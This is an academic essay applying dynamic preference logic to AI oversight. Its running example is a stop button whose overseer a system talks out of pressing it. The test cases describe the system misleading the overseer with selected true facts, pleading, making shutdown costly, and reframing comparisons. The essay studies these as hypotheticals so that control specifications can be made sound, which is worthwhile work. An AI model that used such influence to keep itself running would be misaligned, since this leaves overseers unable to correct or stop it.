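# Logics of preference change and AI influence on what overseers want

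## An overseer who can stop a system but no longer wants to

Preference logic studies reasoning about what is better than what. Halldén and von Wright laid its foundations in the 1950s and 1960s with principles for the word "better", and later logicians tied such principles to rankings of possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), logic and the theory of rational choice both traditionally took these rankings as fixed. Dynamic preference logic instead describes how a ranking changes after a suggestion, a command or a piece of news.

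A common safeguard in the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is a person who can stop the system. Call that person the overseer, H, and the system A. A control specification is a formal statement of what must stay true for H to count as being in control. An obvious candidate is that H can stop A, written ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ stopped in logics of strategy. But A may talk to H, work beside H for months or change what H stands to lose, until H will not press the button. The formula stays true because H is still able to stop A. Sometimes nothing has gone wrong, since people also change their minds for good reasons. A specification that mentions only ability cannot distinguish these cases from those in which something has gone wrong.

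### What "can stop" means

The notation comes from Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman's *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002). Their models are games in which every player, at each step, picks one of the moves available in the current state, and the combination of moves determines the next state. A strategy is a rule that specifies a player's move after every possible history of the game. The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩φ is true in a state if H has a strategy that brings about φ whatever the other players do.

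This is more than mere possibility. Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference with a processor that needs access to a memory cell. An older temporal logic can express that all the processors together could let it read and write, while the new formula expresses that it can get access even if the others do not cooperate. Likewise, a stop button that works only when A cooperates does not make ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ stopped true. In another of their examples, one requirement is that a controller can always make a train in the gate leave it within a single step. Replacing the controller with H, the train with A, and "in the gate" with "running" gives a reasonable first specification of a stop button: in every state the game can reach, if A is running, H can make it stop in the next step.

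A small game, which is not from Alur and colleagues, satisfies this specification but can still leave A running. In state q0, A is running and H is inclined to stop it. In q1, A is running and H is not inclined to stop it. In q2, A has stopped for good. In both q0 and q1, H can press or wait, and pressing leads to q2 whatever A does. If H waits in q0 to hear A out, the game stays in q0 if A is silent and moves to q1 if A speaks. It then stays in q1 for as long as H waits. The strategy "press at once" guarantees a stop from both q0 and q1, so the specification holds in every state. Yet if H presses only when inclined to stop A, then A runs forever once the game reaches q1. The definition covers all the strategies available to H, including those H would never follow.

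Li, Lorini and Mittelmann (2025), in *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games*, observe that most logics of this family leave out agents' preferences, because they describe how joint choices determine an outcome. (Their own logic adds a notion of rational ability, which counts only strategies that are not dominated given the agent's preferences.) Jamroga points out that strategies in alternating-time logic are also revocable, so when one ability formula is nested inside another, the player is again free to choose any strategy. This is mostly good for an overseer, since a decision to wait today doesn't reduce what H can do tomorrow. It also means that a resolution H formed in q0 to press tomorrow, whatever happens, has no effect in the specification.

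It seems better to leave H's moves in q1 alone and represent what H wants separately. Repairing the specification by deleting "press", on the ground that someone who cannot bring themselves to press cannot press, would as a general rule turn every change of mind into a loss of control. If an engineer has repaired A, and H knows this and sees no reason to press, H no longer wants to stop A but surely still can. Some forms of influence on H, however, may well resemble the cases critics raise against the conditional analysis of ability. On that analysis, a person can do something if they would do it were they to choose or try to. The critics describe people whose psychology prevents them from choosing it in the first place, so that the conditional is true although the ability seems to be missing.

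A related difficulty is that, in the basic version of the logic, a strategy can depend on the actual state of the game even if a real person could not observe it. For example, if A must never run for more than one step while it is faulty, H can ensure this with the strategy "press whenever A is faulty". The corresponding ability formula stays true even if A has convinced H that there is no fault. Alur and colleagues consider players who have only partial information about the state, but they show that checking whether a formula holds in such models is undecidable in general. The model therefore also needs to represent what H believes.

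### Four worlds and two orders

The stop-button example has two atomic propositions: s, "the system is stopped", and f, "the system is faulty". Together they yield four worlds. H likes it best when the system runs and is sound. A stopped system comes second, and because it does nothing, H does not care whether it is faulty. A faulty system that runs comes last. With x ≼ y for "y is at least as good as x", x ≺ y for "y is strictly better" and x ∼ y for "equally good", H's preference order is:

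running-faulty ≺ stopped-faulty ∼ stopped-sound ≺ running-sound

The pattern comes from a sushi example in Lang and van der Torre's *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, which does not apply it to oversight. A diner likes eating fresh sushi best and eating old sushi least, and ranks not eating in between, whether or not the fish is fresh. The overseer's preferences have the same structure, with "running" in place of "eating" and "sound" in place of "fresh". The diner at first believes the fish is fresh and then hears otherwise, whereas H starts out believing the bad news, f, and therefore wants to stop the system.

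Beliefs need an order of their own. A plausibility order ranks the same worlds by how likely or normal H takes them to be, and H believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds. Van Benthem (2008), in *For Better or for Worse*, notes that logicians use very similar models for preference and for plausibility, although the two coincide only for "very wishful thinkers". At the outset H's two orders look like this:

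| World | Place in the preference order | Place in the plausibility order |
|---|---|---|
| running-sound | best | lower |
| stopped-sound | middle | lower |
| stopped-faulty | middle | top |
| running-faulty | worst | top |

H regards the two faulty worlds as equally plausible, meaning that H has no settled expectation about whether the system will stop. This is natural, since H is about to decide that.

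The modeller has chosen to make the two stopped worlds equally good for H rather than incomparable. Van Benthem and Liu's *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade* allows worlds that an agent cannot compare, while Lang and van der Torre require every pair of worlds to be comparable. The stop-button example meets this stricter requirement, but preference upgrades, which change the preference order itself, can behave differently where worlds are incomparable.

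The other choice is to include f. Van Benthem retells a story in which someone is indifferent between a house near a park and a house in town, then prefers the town house on learning that a freeway will run past the park. A model with only two worlds, one for each purchase, represents this as a change in the preference order. If the worlds also settle whether there is a freeway, there are four of them, and the order stays the same while the buyer learns a fact. H would have the two-world problem if the language had only the atom s. An overseer who decides to let the system run after hearing that the fault is gone would look just like one whose tastes have changed. A control specification written in that language could not treat the two differently.

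### From ranking worlds to wanting something

H's wish to stop the system is a preference for the proposition "stopped" over the proposition "running". Each proposition is true in two of the four worlds, and the ranking of those worlds does not yet settle how the two pairs compare.

The basic modality of van Benthem and Liu is ⟨pref⟩φ, which is true in a world if φ is true in some world at least as good. As they point out, this does not mean "H prefers φ", because it is too weak. In the running-faulty world, every world is at least as good as the current one, so ⟨pref⟩s and ⟨pref⟩¬s are both true there, and on this reading H would prefer both stopping A and keeping it running. The counterpart [pref]φ, "φ is true in all worlds at least as good", is too strong. Since running-sound is at least as good as every world, [pref]s is true in none of the four, although H does want to stop A. Van Benthem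 and Liu use the modality to define other notions. With an operator K for knowledge, for instance, they define regret as ⟨pref⟩φ ∧ K¬φ, which means that φ is true in some world at least as good as this one and the agent knows that φ is false here. If H knew that A was faulty, H would regret in this sense that A was not sound and running, but would still want to stop it.

To get from worlds to propositions one has to lift the order from single worlds to sets of worlds. Lang and van der Torre define three ways of doing so, each of which requires that neither set be empty:

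- Strong lifting: H prefers φ to ψ if every φ-world is better than every ψ-world.
- Optimistic lifting: H prefers φ to ψ if the best φ-worlds are better than the best ψ-worlds.
- Pessimistic lifting: H prefers φ to ψ if the worst φ-worlds are better than the worst ψ-worlds.

Leaving beliefs aside for now, the running worlds are the best and worst of the four, and the stopped worlds lie between them. An optimistic H, who compares the best running world with the best stopped world, therefore prefers running, while a pessimistic H, who compares the worst ones, prefers stopping. On the strong lifting, H prefers neither. Lang and van der Torre mention a fourth option, which requires only that some φ-world be better than some ψ-world, but reject it as much too weak because an agent could then prefer both a proposition and its negation. H would do so here, because stopped-faulty is better than running-faulty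 and running-sound is better than stopped-sound.

Van Benthem and Liu offer U(ψ → ⟨pref⟩φ) as a formula for "the agent prefers φ to ψ", where U means "in all worlds". It requires every ψ-world to have some φ-world that is at least as good. Where all worlds are comparable and finite in number, this amounts to comparing the best worlds on each side, so it is the optimistic lifting with "at least as good" in place of "better". For the four worlds, it favours running. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry prints this lifting in two versions that run in opposite directions, so readers have to check which side counts as preferred. Van Benthem reports that no consensus has emerged on a single notion of preference between propositions, and suggests that this may be an advantage, since different situations call for different comparisons.

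Everyday speech often relies on another comparison. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson recalls telling his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square one that is otherwise much the same, not that any round table is better than any square one. Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus* preference, meaning that everything else is equal. For H, the comparison has to hold fixed whether the system is faulty. H prefers stopping in the faulty worlds and running in the sound ones, so H has no preference between stopping and running that holds in both. H wants to stop the system only because H believes it is faulty.

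Lang and van der Torre account for that belief by comparing fewer worlds. The method used here for H applies a lifting to only the most plausible stopped worlds and the most plausible running worlds. Because H believes f, each side has just one world, stopped-faulty and running-faulty, so all three liftings give the same result, which is that H prefers to stop. The table shows what H prefers under other beliefs, with the preference order unchanged.

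| What H believes | Strong | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is faulty | stop | stop | stop |
| The system is sound | run | run | run |
| Neither (all four worlds equally plausible) | no preference | run | stop |

The middle row matches the diner's situation before the news about the fish. Suppose H presses the button only when H prefers stopping. The bottom row then means that, to keep running, A has to convince a pessimistic overseer that there is no fault, but only has to make an optimistic overseer, or one who follows the strong lifting, unsure whether there is one. This is a reason to want pessimistic overseers, although a pessimist who is undecided will also stop a system that has no fault.

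Lang and van der Torre also describe an alternative, which they take from Boutilier. It first selects the most plausible worlds overall, then compares the stopped and running ones among them. The two methods agree as long as H regards neither stopping nor running as exceptional. They can give different results if H becomes convinced that nobody will ever press the button. The most plausible worlds then include no stopped ones to compare with the running ones, so on Boutilier's method H no longer prefers stopping, only because H does not expect it to happen. An overseer's resignation should not count as a change in what the overseer wants, which is a reason to prefer the method used in the table.

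Both methods rank worlds without measuring how much more plausible or preferable one is than another, which limits their use for oversight. Van Benthem concedes that nothing in these logics matches the role of expected value in decision theory. Suppose H thinks that A is very probably sound but sees a one-in-fifty chance of a disastrous fault. If H's plausibility order puts the sound worlds on top, H prefers to let the system run, however terrible the world in which a faulty A keeps running. A decision theorist would weigh the disaster by its probability and might well stop the system. The stop-button example is therefore most trustworthy when H has a settled belief about the fault, and least trustworthy when the main concern is a small risk of great harm.

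### Six test cases

In this model, H can lose the desire to stop the system either because the plausibility order has changed, as with the diner, or because the preference order has. Lang and van der Torre illustrate the second case with an example from Hansson, in which someone grows tired of a favourite mustard and starts to prefer another brand. H may also still want to stop the system but refrain because pressing now has greater drawbacks.

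The six cases below, devised for the stop-button example, cover these possibilities and some that are harder to place. Van Benthem and Liu model the bare appeal with a friend who says "Let's take a trip!" to someone who is indifferent between travelling and staying at home. In each of the six cases, H at first believes that the system is faulty and wants to stop it, but ends up leaving it running. The button works throughout, and the fault is gone only in the first case.

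1. True report: an engineer has repaired the fault, and A truthfully tells H so.
2. Misleading selection: A tells H nothing but true facts, chosen so that H wrongly concludes that the fault is gone.
3. Bare appeal: A asks H to let it run and offers no new fact.
4. Cost: A arranges matters so that stopping it would cost H a week's work.
5. Moral argument: A presents a sound moral argument for letting it run despite the fault, and H accepts it.
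6. Habituation: over months of daily work with A, H slowly ceases to mind the fault.

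## Preference upgrade without change of belief

In the bare-appeal case, A simply asks, and H loses the wish to stop it without learning anything about the fault. Van Benthem and Liu designed their dynamic epistemic upgrade logic for such changes. They call a change in someone's knowledge an "update" and a change in someone's ranking of worlds an "upgrade". Despite the name, an upgrade may leave a person with worse preferences than before.

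### Suggestions and commands as operations on a ranking

A model in this logic has a set of worlds, a record of which atomic propositions are true in each, and two relations for every agent. One relation connects the worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. The agent knows φ, written Kφ, if φ is true in all the worlds connected to the current one. The other relation is the preference order, where x ≼ y means that y is at least as good as x. It must be transitive, and every world must be at least as good as itself, but some pairs of worlds may be incomparable. If x ≼ y is drawn as an arrow from x to y, equally good worlds have arrows in both directions and incomparable worlds have none.

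The suggestion ♯φ deletes every arrow from a φ-world to a not-φ world. It adds no arrows and does not change the facts or anyone's knowledge. Someone who is indifferent between taking a trip and staying at home has arrows both ways, so accepting "Let's take a trip!" removes the arrow towards home and leaves a strict preference for the trip. Someone who cannot compare the two has no arrow between them, so the suggestion has no effect. For this case, van Benthem and Liu consider a command that adds an arrow from every not-φ world to every φ-world.

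The link-adding command deletes nothing, so if the agent strictly preferred to stay at home, it only makes the two options equally good. It can also break transitivity. Suppose trip a is better than trip b, and staying at home is at least as good as a. The command adds an arrow from home to b, so arrows now run from a to home and from home to b, but none runs from a to b. Suggestions preserve transitivity, as van Benthem and Liu prove. Suppose the arrows from x to y and from y to z survive ♯φ, but the arrow from x to z does not. Then x is a φ-world and z is not. If y is a φ-world, ♯φ would have removed the arrow from y to z, and if y is a not-φ world, it would have removed the arrow from x to y.

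The radical upgrade ⇑φ ranks every φ-world above every not-φ-world and keeps the old order within each group. Van Benthem and Liu introduce it for default rules of the form "normally, φ", where the best worlds after the change should all be φ-worlds. When φ is a plain statement of fact, such as "the system is running", ⇑φ has the same result as ♯φ followed by the link-adding command.

### Calculating the result in advance

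The formula ⟨♯φ⟩ψ means that ψ is true after the suggestion φ. (Every suggestion has exactly one result in a given model, so the version with square brackets, [♯φ]ψ, means the same.) A reduction axiom is an equivalence that turns such a statement about the result into a statement about the situation beforehand. Three of them carry most of the weight here:

- For an atomic proposition p: ⟨♯φ⟩p ↔ p.
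- For knowledge: ⟨♯φ⟩Kψ ↔ K⟨♯φ⟩ψ.
- For preference: ⟨♯φ⟩⟨pref⟩ψ ↔ (¬φ ∧ ⟨pref⟩⟨♯φ⟩ψ) ∨ ⟨pref⟩(φ ∧ ⟨♯φ⟩ψ).

The axiom for atoms implies that a suggestion does not change the facts. The axiom for knowledge implies that H knows ψ after a suggestion if and only if H knew beforehand that ψ would be true after it. Together, the axioms imply that a suggestion does not change which plain facts H knows.

The axiom for preference follows the deletion rule. The formula ⟨pref⟩ψ is true in a world if ψ is true in some world that is at least as good. After ♯φ, an arrow to such a world remains if the current world is a not-φ-world or the arrow leads to a φ-world, because the suggestion deletes only arrows from φ-worlds to not-φ-worlds. The operator ⟨♯φ⟩ stays in front of ψ on the right because ψ may itself be about preferences, and the suggestion may have changed whether it is true.

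There are similar axioms for negation, conjunction and "in all worlds". Together they move the operator ⟨♯φ⟩ inwards until it stands only before atoms, where it disappears. If a formula contains several such operators, the innermost is eliminated first. Every formula about suggestions is therefore equivalent to a static formula, one without any operator for change. The logic is complete because every valid formula has a valid static equivalent, which can be proved from the known axioms for the static logic, and the reduction axioms lead from there back to the original. The extended version of van Benthem and Liu's paper lists those static axioms as the standard modal systems S4 for [pref] and S5 for K and U, together with two principles stating that whatever is true in all worlds is known, and is true in all worlds at least as good. The logic is also decidable, since a procedure that decides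 the static logic can be run on the translated formula. The procedure may be slow, because ⟨♯φ⟩ψ occurs twice on the right-hand side of the preference axiom and nested preferences can make the translation double in length at each level.

This also means that the operators for change add no expressive power. *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* (2019) gives the corresponding result for a related logic with announcements, radical upgrades and a form of contraction. This is good for oversight because any question expressible in the language about what H will want after accepting a suggestion can be translated into a question about H's present ranking, so one can answer it before A makes the suggestion.

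Suggestions are only one of many operations with this property. Write R for the set of arrows. Propositional dynamic logic, which computer scientists developed for reasoning about programs, builds complex relations from simple ones. The test ?φ stays at the current world if φ is true there, a semicolon means "and then", and ∪ means "or". In this notation the suggestion and the radical upgrade replace R as follows:

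- ♯φ: R becomes (?¬φ; R) ∪ (R; ?φ).
- ⇑φ: R becomes (?φ; R; ?φ) ∪ (?¬φ; R; ?¬φ) ∪ (?¬φ; ⊤; ?φ), where ⊤ connects every world to every other.

Van Benthem and Liu show that every change definable in this way, without the operation "repeat any number of times", has a complete set of reduction axioms. The reason is that such a definition always unfolds into a finite list of alternatives, each a finite chain of tests and arrows, and the laws of dynamic logic translate each chain into ordinary modal formulas. Unlimited repetition would produce an endless list. For ⇑φ the method yields an axiom with three alternatives:

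⟨⇑φ⟩⟨pref⟩ψ ↔ (φ ∧ ⟨pref⟩(φ ∧ ⟨⇑φ⟩ψ)) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ⟨pref⟩(¬φ ∧ ⟨⇑φ⟩ψ)) ∨ (¬φ ∧ E(φ ∧ ⟨⇑φ⟩ψ))

Here E means "in some world". (The version printed in van Benthem's later survey lacks the φ after E, and without it the axiom would make any world whatever at least as good as a not-φ world.)

Van Benthem and Liu also allow preferences between events, as well as between worlds. In their "product upgrade", one world-event pair is at least as good as another if its world and its event are both at least as good. A suggestion is then a special case with two events, "seeing that φ" and "seeing that not φ", where the agent prefers the first. They value this version partly because people may care about what they do as well as how things turn out. For example, an overseer might dislike pressing the button, whatever follows from it.

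### "Do not stop it"

H's ranking before the appeal is running-faulty ≺ stopped-faulty ∼ stopped-sound ≺ running-sound. H believes f and therefore wants to stop the system. Now A says "Do not stop it", and H takes this as the suggestion ♯¬s. In running-faulty, ⟨pref⟩s used to be true, since both stopped worlds were better. The preference axiom, with ¬s for φ and s for ψ, determines where ⟨pref⟩s is true afterwards:

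1. ⟨♯¬s⟩⟨pref⟩s is equivalent to (s ∧ ⟨pref⟩⟨♯¬s⟩s) ∨ ⟨pref⟩(¬s ∧ ⟨♯¬s⟩s).
2. Since s is atomic, ⟨♯¬s⟩s is just s, which gives (s ∧ ⟨pref⟩s) ∨ ⟨pref⟩(¬s ∧ s).
3. No world makes both ¬s and s true, so only s ∧ ⟨pref⟩s remains.
4. Every world is at least as good as itself, so s already implies ⟨pref⟩s, and the whole formula reduces to s.

After the appeal, only the stopped worlds have a stopped world at least as good as themselves. The suggestion deleted only the two arrows from running-faulty to the stopped worlds, so running-faulty is now incomparable with them. Running-faulty and the stopped worlds are all still worse than running-sound. When H compares the most plausible stopped world (stopped-faulty) with the most plausible running world (running-faulty), neither is better. H therefore no longer prefers to stop the system, though H does not prefer to let it run either. If H presses only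 when H prefers stopping, H will now wait.

The radical upgrade ⇑¬s goes further and puts both running worlds above both stopped ones, giving the ranking stopped-faulty ∼ stopped-sound ≺ running-faulty ≺ running-sound. H now prefers letting a faulty system run to stopping it. After either operation, ⟨pref⟩s reduces to s, but the two differ on whether a faulty running system is at least as good as the current situation. After ♯¬s, ⟨pref⟩(¬s ∧ f) is still true only in running-faulty. After ⇑¬s, it is also true in the stopped worlds, because the last alternative in the axiom requires only that a running-faulty world exist.

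The table compares these results with those of the link-adding command and of two opposed suggestions. The last column shows H's preference between stopping and running while H still believes f.

| Change H accepts | Ranking afterwards | H's preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | running-faulty ≺ both stopped worlds ≺ running-sound | stop |
| ♯¬s | running-faulty and both stopped worlds ≺ running-sound; running-faulty incomparable with stopping | none |
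| Link-adding command for ¬s | running-faulty ∼ both stopped worlds ≺ running-sound | none (indifferent) |
| ⇑¬s | both stopped worlds ≺ running-faulty ≺ running-sound | run |
| ♯s and ♯¬s, in either order | running-faulty ≺ running-sound; no running world comparable with a stopped one | none |

H believes f throughout. Van Benthem and Liu's models cover knowledge and have no plausibility order, so the stop-button example adds one that upgrades leave unchanged. This addition is possible because, as van Benthem observes, one can merge any complete dynamic logic of belief change with any logic of preference upgrade. H's belief is also true, because A is faulty. A has asserted nothing, concealed nothing and caused no false belief, so it obeys a rule against deceiving H in every row of the table, including the one in which H has come to prefer a faulty running system to a stopped one.

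Accepting ♯¬s also changes H's preferences more widely than one would expect from the occasion. H prefers stopping only if some running world is worse than some stopped world, and after the suggestion none is, whatever H later comes to believe. Suppose H accepts the appeal because the fault seems minor, and an engineer then reports that it is dangerous. If the model distinguishes the two faults, the suggestion has also deleted the arrows from running to stopping in the dangerous worlds, and H does not regain them on hearing the report. A narrower suggestion avoids this. With m for "the fault is minor", ♯¬(s ∧ m) deletes only preferences for worlds in which H stops a system with a minor fault, so an H who believes the fault is dangerous still prefers to stop. "Do not stop it" could express either suggestion, so whoever models the case has to decide which one H accepted, and a careful overseer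 would want to make the same decision.

### Gaps in the ranking and opposed advice

A suggestion can make worlds incomparable that were comparable before, as ♯¬s does with running-faulty and the stopped worlds. Some critics regard this loss of connectedness as a basic defect of the whole approach, since decision theory and game theory usually start from complete rankings. Van Benthem instead concludes that if a natural operation breaks a requirement on preferences, the requirement was fragile to begin with. His view seems more useful for an overseer, because people are sometimes talked out of a firm view without acquiring another. A logic that requires complete rankings would have to represent such a person as indifferent. But any small advantage can tip an indifferent person, whereas someone who cannot compare two options may stay undecided even when one of them improves a little.

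A suggestion can also make people lose some knowledge of their own preferences. Van Benthem and Liu describe someone who does not know whether they are asleep or awake but knows that they prefer being asleep. After the suggestion that waking life is not so bad, the person still prefers being asleep if they are asleep, but not if they are awake. Since they cannot tell which they are, they no longer know whether they prefer being asleep.

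The stop-button model behaves in the same way. Suppose the status lamp is broken, so that H knows A is faulty but does not know whether it has stopped. Before the appeal, ⟨pref⟩s is true in both faulty worlds, so H knows it. After the appeal, ⟨pref⟩s is equivalent to s, so by the knowledge axiom H knows ⟨pref⟩s only if H knows s. H does not know s, and therefore no longer knows ⟨pref⟩s. Van Benthem and Liu suggest two remedies. One is to delete matching arrows in all the worlds the agent cannot tell apart. The other is to study only "reasonable" or "sensible" suggestions, their terms for those that never damage this kind of self-knowledge.

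The loss is less alarming than it sounds, because H's wish to stop the system is a lifted preference, such as U(ψ → ⟨pref⟩φ), which has the same truth value in every world. The truth of ⟨pref⟩s, by contrast, depends on the world at which it is evaluated. Under the static axioms, whatever is true in all worlds is known, so an overseer who has lost the wish to stop A can still notice that it has gone.

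Suppose a colleague says "Stop it" and A says "Do not stop it", and H accepts both. These suggestions don't produce a contradiction, whereas two conflicting announcements of fact could not both be true. Together, ♯s and ♯¬s delete all the arrows between running and stopped worlds, in whichever order they come. H is left without any preference between stopping and running, even on the assumption that A is faulty. A can therefore cancel the colleague's advice without being more persuasive than the colleague, as long as H accepts A's suggestion too.

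The order of radical upgrades matters a great deal because the last one takes priority. If H accepts ⇑s and then ⇑¬s, the result is the same as if the colleague had never spoken. Van Benthem and Liu think this gives too much weight to whatever someone heard last. They note that people often settle such conflicts by ranking the speakers by authority, but they leave this ranking out of their logic. The ranking may well matter most for oversight, since it would place a colleague's instruction above a request from the system under review.

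The operations also differ in how they can be undone. Suggestions only delete arrows, so once ♯¬s has taken effect, no sequence of suggestions can return H to the original ranking. Radical upgrades can, because they add arrows. If the colleague responds with ⇑s, however, H ranks stopping above everything, including a sound running system. The upgrade ⇑(s ∨ ¬f), for "the system is stopped or sound", restores the original ranking because it puts running-faulty back at the bottom and keeps the order of the other three worlds. To choose it, the colleague has to know which world H used to rank last.

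### Reasons behind a ranking

So far the ranking of worlds has been the starting point. De Jongh and Liu, whose work van Benthem surveys, derive that ranking from the criteria people use to compare things. A buyer may compare cars by price, safety and comfort, in that order of importance. Formally, the criteria are a list of propositions, ordered by importance. The first proposition on which two worlds differ decides between them, and the world where it is true is better. If they differ on none, they are equally good.

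H's ranking can come from a list of two criteria, in order of priority. The first is safety, which requires that no faulty system is running, and the second is service, which requires that the system is running. Only running-faulty fails on safety, so it ranks last. Service then puts running-sound above the two stopped worlds, which remain tied. This is the ranking H has had from the start.

On this approach, a preference changes when the list changes. De Jongh and Liu study four operations: reordering the list, adding a criterion at the front, adding one at the end, and inserting one at a given place. These have complete logics too. Liu shows that putting φ at the front changes the ranking of worlds in the same way as the radical upgrade ⇑φ. A criterion added at the end can break ties but never reverses a strict preference. In H's case, swapping safety and service gives the same ranking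 as ⇑¬s. H can therefore come to prefer a faulty running system without gaining or losing a value, because service now matters more than safety.

A single list always yields a complete ranking, so it cannot produce the gap that ♯¬s leaves. That requires a generalisation by Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens, also in van Benthem's survey, which arranges the criteria in a graph where some may have no order of importance between them. Suppose H keeps safety and service but no longer ranks either above the other. Running-faulty is better on service and the stopped worlds are better on safety, so they become incomparable. The other comparisons stay the same, which gives exactly the ranking after ♯¬s. In the stop-button example, the suggestion therefore amounts to H no longer putting safety first, while the radical upgrade amounts to H putting service first.

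This makes the upgrades easier to recognise in a real conversation, but it also shows that a ranking of worlds leaves out H's reasons for it. The same ranking could come from a different list, with "the system is running and sound" at the front and "the system is stopped" behind it. Swapping these two makes H rank stopping above even a sound running system, whereas swapping safety and service made H rank stopping last. Predicting the effect of a reordering therefore requires knowing H's reasons, and two overseers may have different reasons even if they would answer every question about the four worlds alike.

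### Asking and getting one's way

One objection is that people do not always change their preferences when asked, whereas ♯¬s has no precondition and always succeeds. If the operator stood for A's request, A could remove any overseer's wish to stop it just by asking. Van Benthem and Liu anticipate this objection when they write that a command makes some worlds preferred to others, "at least, if we accept the preference induced by the issuer". Van Benthem likewise calls "suggestion" an informal reading of the operator, not a full analysis of what suggestions are.

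Yamada (2010), in *Scorekeeping and Dynamic Logics of Speech Acts*, sees an important gap in this proviso and describes it using the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between illocutionary and perlocutionary acts. Illocutionary acts, such as ordering, urging and warning, are acts a speaker performs in saying something. An order is still an order even if the recipient doesn't intend to obey it. Perlocutionary acts, such as persuading and alarming, also require the words to have a real effect on the hearer's feelings, thoughts or actions. Austin noticed that we can say "I warn you that" but not "I convince you that".

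Yamada therefore gives commands a separate logic, in which they change obligations. Each agent has a relation that connects a world to those in which the agent's obligations are met. A command to bring about φ deletes the connections to worlds where φ is false. In one of his examples, a boss in a hot office tells an employee to open the window, and opening it becomes obligatory for the employee, whatever the employee wants. The obligation follows for any φ that does not mention obligations. Van Benthem and Liu point out that their format also covers this operation. However, the operation would not work as a preference upgrade, because it also deletes the connection from each not-φ world to itself, and every world has to be at least as good as itself.

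A refined version of Yamada's logic indexes each obligation to the authority that created it, so contradictory orders from two people give the hearer two conflicting obligations. *Logical dynamics of some speech acts that affect obligations and preferences* (Yamada 2008) combines this version with van Benthem and Liu's preference upgrades, and the resulting logic represents commands and changes of preference by separate operations.

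In the stop-button case, the distinction separates A's bare appeal from H's acceptance of it. A asks H to let it run, which creates no obligation because A has no authority over H. The operators ♯¬s and ⇑¬s describe only H's acceptance, so the calculations above show what H will want if H accepts the appeal. How often people accept such appeals is an empirical question that the logic does not address. We can represent this uncertainty by letting either ♯¬s or no change follow the appeal. A statement ψ is then certain to hold afterwards only if both ψ and ⟨♯¬s⟩ψ are true beforehand. If ψ is "H prefers stopping a faulty system to running it", ⟨♯¬s⟩ψ is false, so this preference is not certain to survive as long as H might accept the appeal.

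Yamada's separation also shows how an obligation may protect an overseer. Suppose H's employer has ordered H to stop the system. If H then accepts A's appeal, H's preferences change but the obligation does not, because the upgrade operates on a different relation. H ought to press the button but no longer wants to. Many institutions rely on this separation, and expect a safety inspector to close a factory when required, whether or not the inspector wants to. But the obligation does not by itself stop the system, and an overseer who no longer wants to press the button may find reasons to delay.

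Even when H accepts the influence, the operators give a casual remark and an impassioned plea the same effect, because a ranking doesn't record how strongly H prefers one world to another. Van Benthem and Liu acknowledge in the extended version of their paper that some intuitions about upgrade depend on numerical utilities, and they propose a second mechanism that adds or subtracts points. With numbers, an appeal could make running slightly more attractive without outweighing H's dislike of a faulty system at large. They leave the exact relationship between the two mechanisms open. For the stop button, the ranking version probably exaggerates the effect of a weak appeal, and it leaves out the way many weak appeals can add up.

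The bare-appeal case is also idealised in that it ignores what H might infer from the request, so that only the preference order changes. In practice, H at least learns that A has made the request, and might treat this as evidence that A has a good reason to continue or that something is wrong with A.

### The same worlds, compared differently

H's lifted preference can also change while the preference order and the plausibility order stay the same. This happens when H changes how to derive a preference between propositions from a ranking of worlds, for instance by comparing the best cases instead of the worst. Chang (2026) develops a logic for such changes in *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting*.

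Chang's motivating example is an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. People tend to choose the certain programme when the description mentions survivors and the gamble when it mentions deaths, although the outcomes are the same. Chang proposes that everyone ranks the outcomes the same way under both descriptions, but that talk of survivors leads people to compare the worst outcomes, while talk of deaths leads them to compare the best. The gamble's worst outcome is worse than saving 200 people and its best outcome is better, so the choice switches. This is one of several readings of the experiment, and it leaves out the probabilities, which people presumably take into account.

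The main theorem does not depend on that reading. It covers every way of lifting that agrees with the ranking of worlds when each proposition is true in just one world. Chang proves that no change in the ranking of worlds can reproduce, across all rankings and propositions, a change from one such lifting to another. The proof uses those single-world propositions, for which the lifted preference is the ranking itself. If two combinations of ranking and lifting always give the same results, they must therefore have the same ranking, and then the liftings must be the same too.

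The proof also suggests a way to tell the two kinds of change apart in an overseer. We can ask H to compare fully described situations, such as a faulty system that is running and a faulty system that has stopped. If H's answers and beliefs are the same as before, but H no longer prefers "stopped" to "running", then the lifting must have changed. After ♯¬s or ⇑¬s, H's answers would be different.

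In Chang's logic, a formula is true or false relative to both a world and a lifting, and the language can name both worlds and liftings. Chang proves the system sound and complete, both in general and for reflexive and transitive rankings, but leaves the interaction between changes of lifting and changes of preference to future work. Nobody has yet shown how to combine this logic with ♯φ and ⇑φ.

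A could influence an undecided overseer with little effort by changing the lifting H uses. An undecided H who compares worst cases wants to stop the system, but will want it to run if A describes the options so that H compares best cases instead. This would not work in the bare-appeal case, because every lifting gives the same answer once H firmly believes that A is faulty.

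## Belief-driven preference change

A bare appeal changes H's ranking of worlds but not H's beliefs. Much of what a system tells its overseer instead changes the overseer's beliefs, and the overseer then wants something different even though the ranking of worlds is the same. Lang and van der Torre argue that observations and messages mainly affect beliefs, and often affect preferences only by changing those beliefs.

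### Four sources of change

Lang and van der Torre distinguish four sources of preference change. People may learn a new fact, as the diner does on hearing that the fish is old. The world may change, as when it starts to rain and someone no longer wants to go for a walk. People may themselves change, as when someone tires of a favourite mustard. Finally, people may take on a new preference by accepting a command or suggestion, without any change of belief.

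New facts and changes in the world both leave the ranking of worlds unchanged. The walker still prefers a walk in the sun to staying in, and staying in to a walk in the rain. Among the six test cases, misleading selection gives H new facts, habituation changes H, and the bare appeal is a suggestion. In the true report, the world changes when an engineer repairs A, and H learns a new fact by hearing about the repair. The cost case also starts with a change in the world, since stopping A has become expensive.

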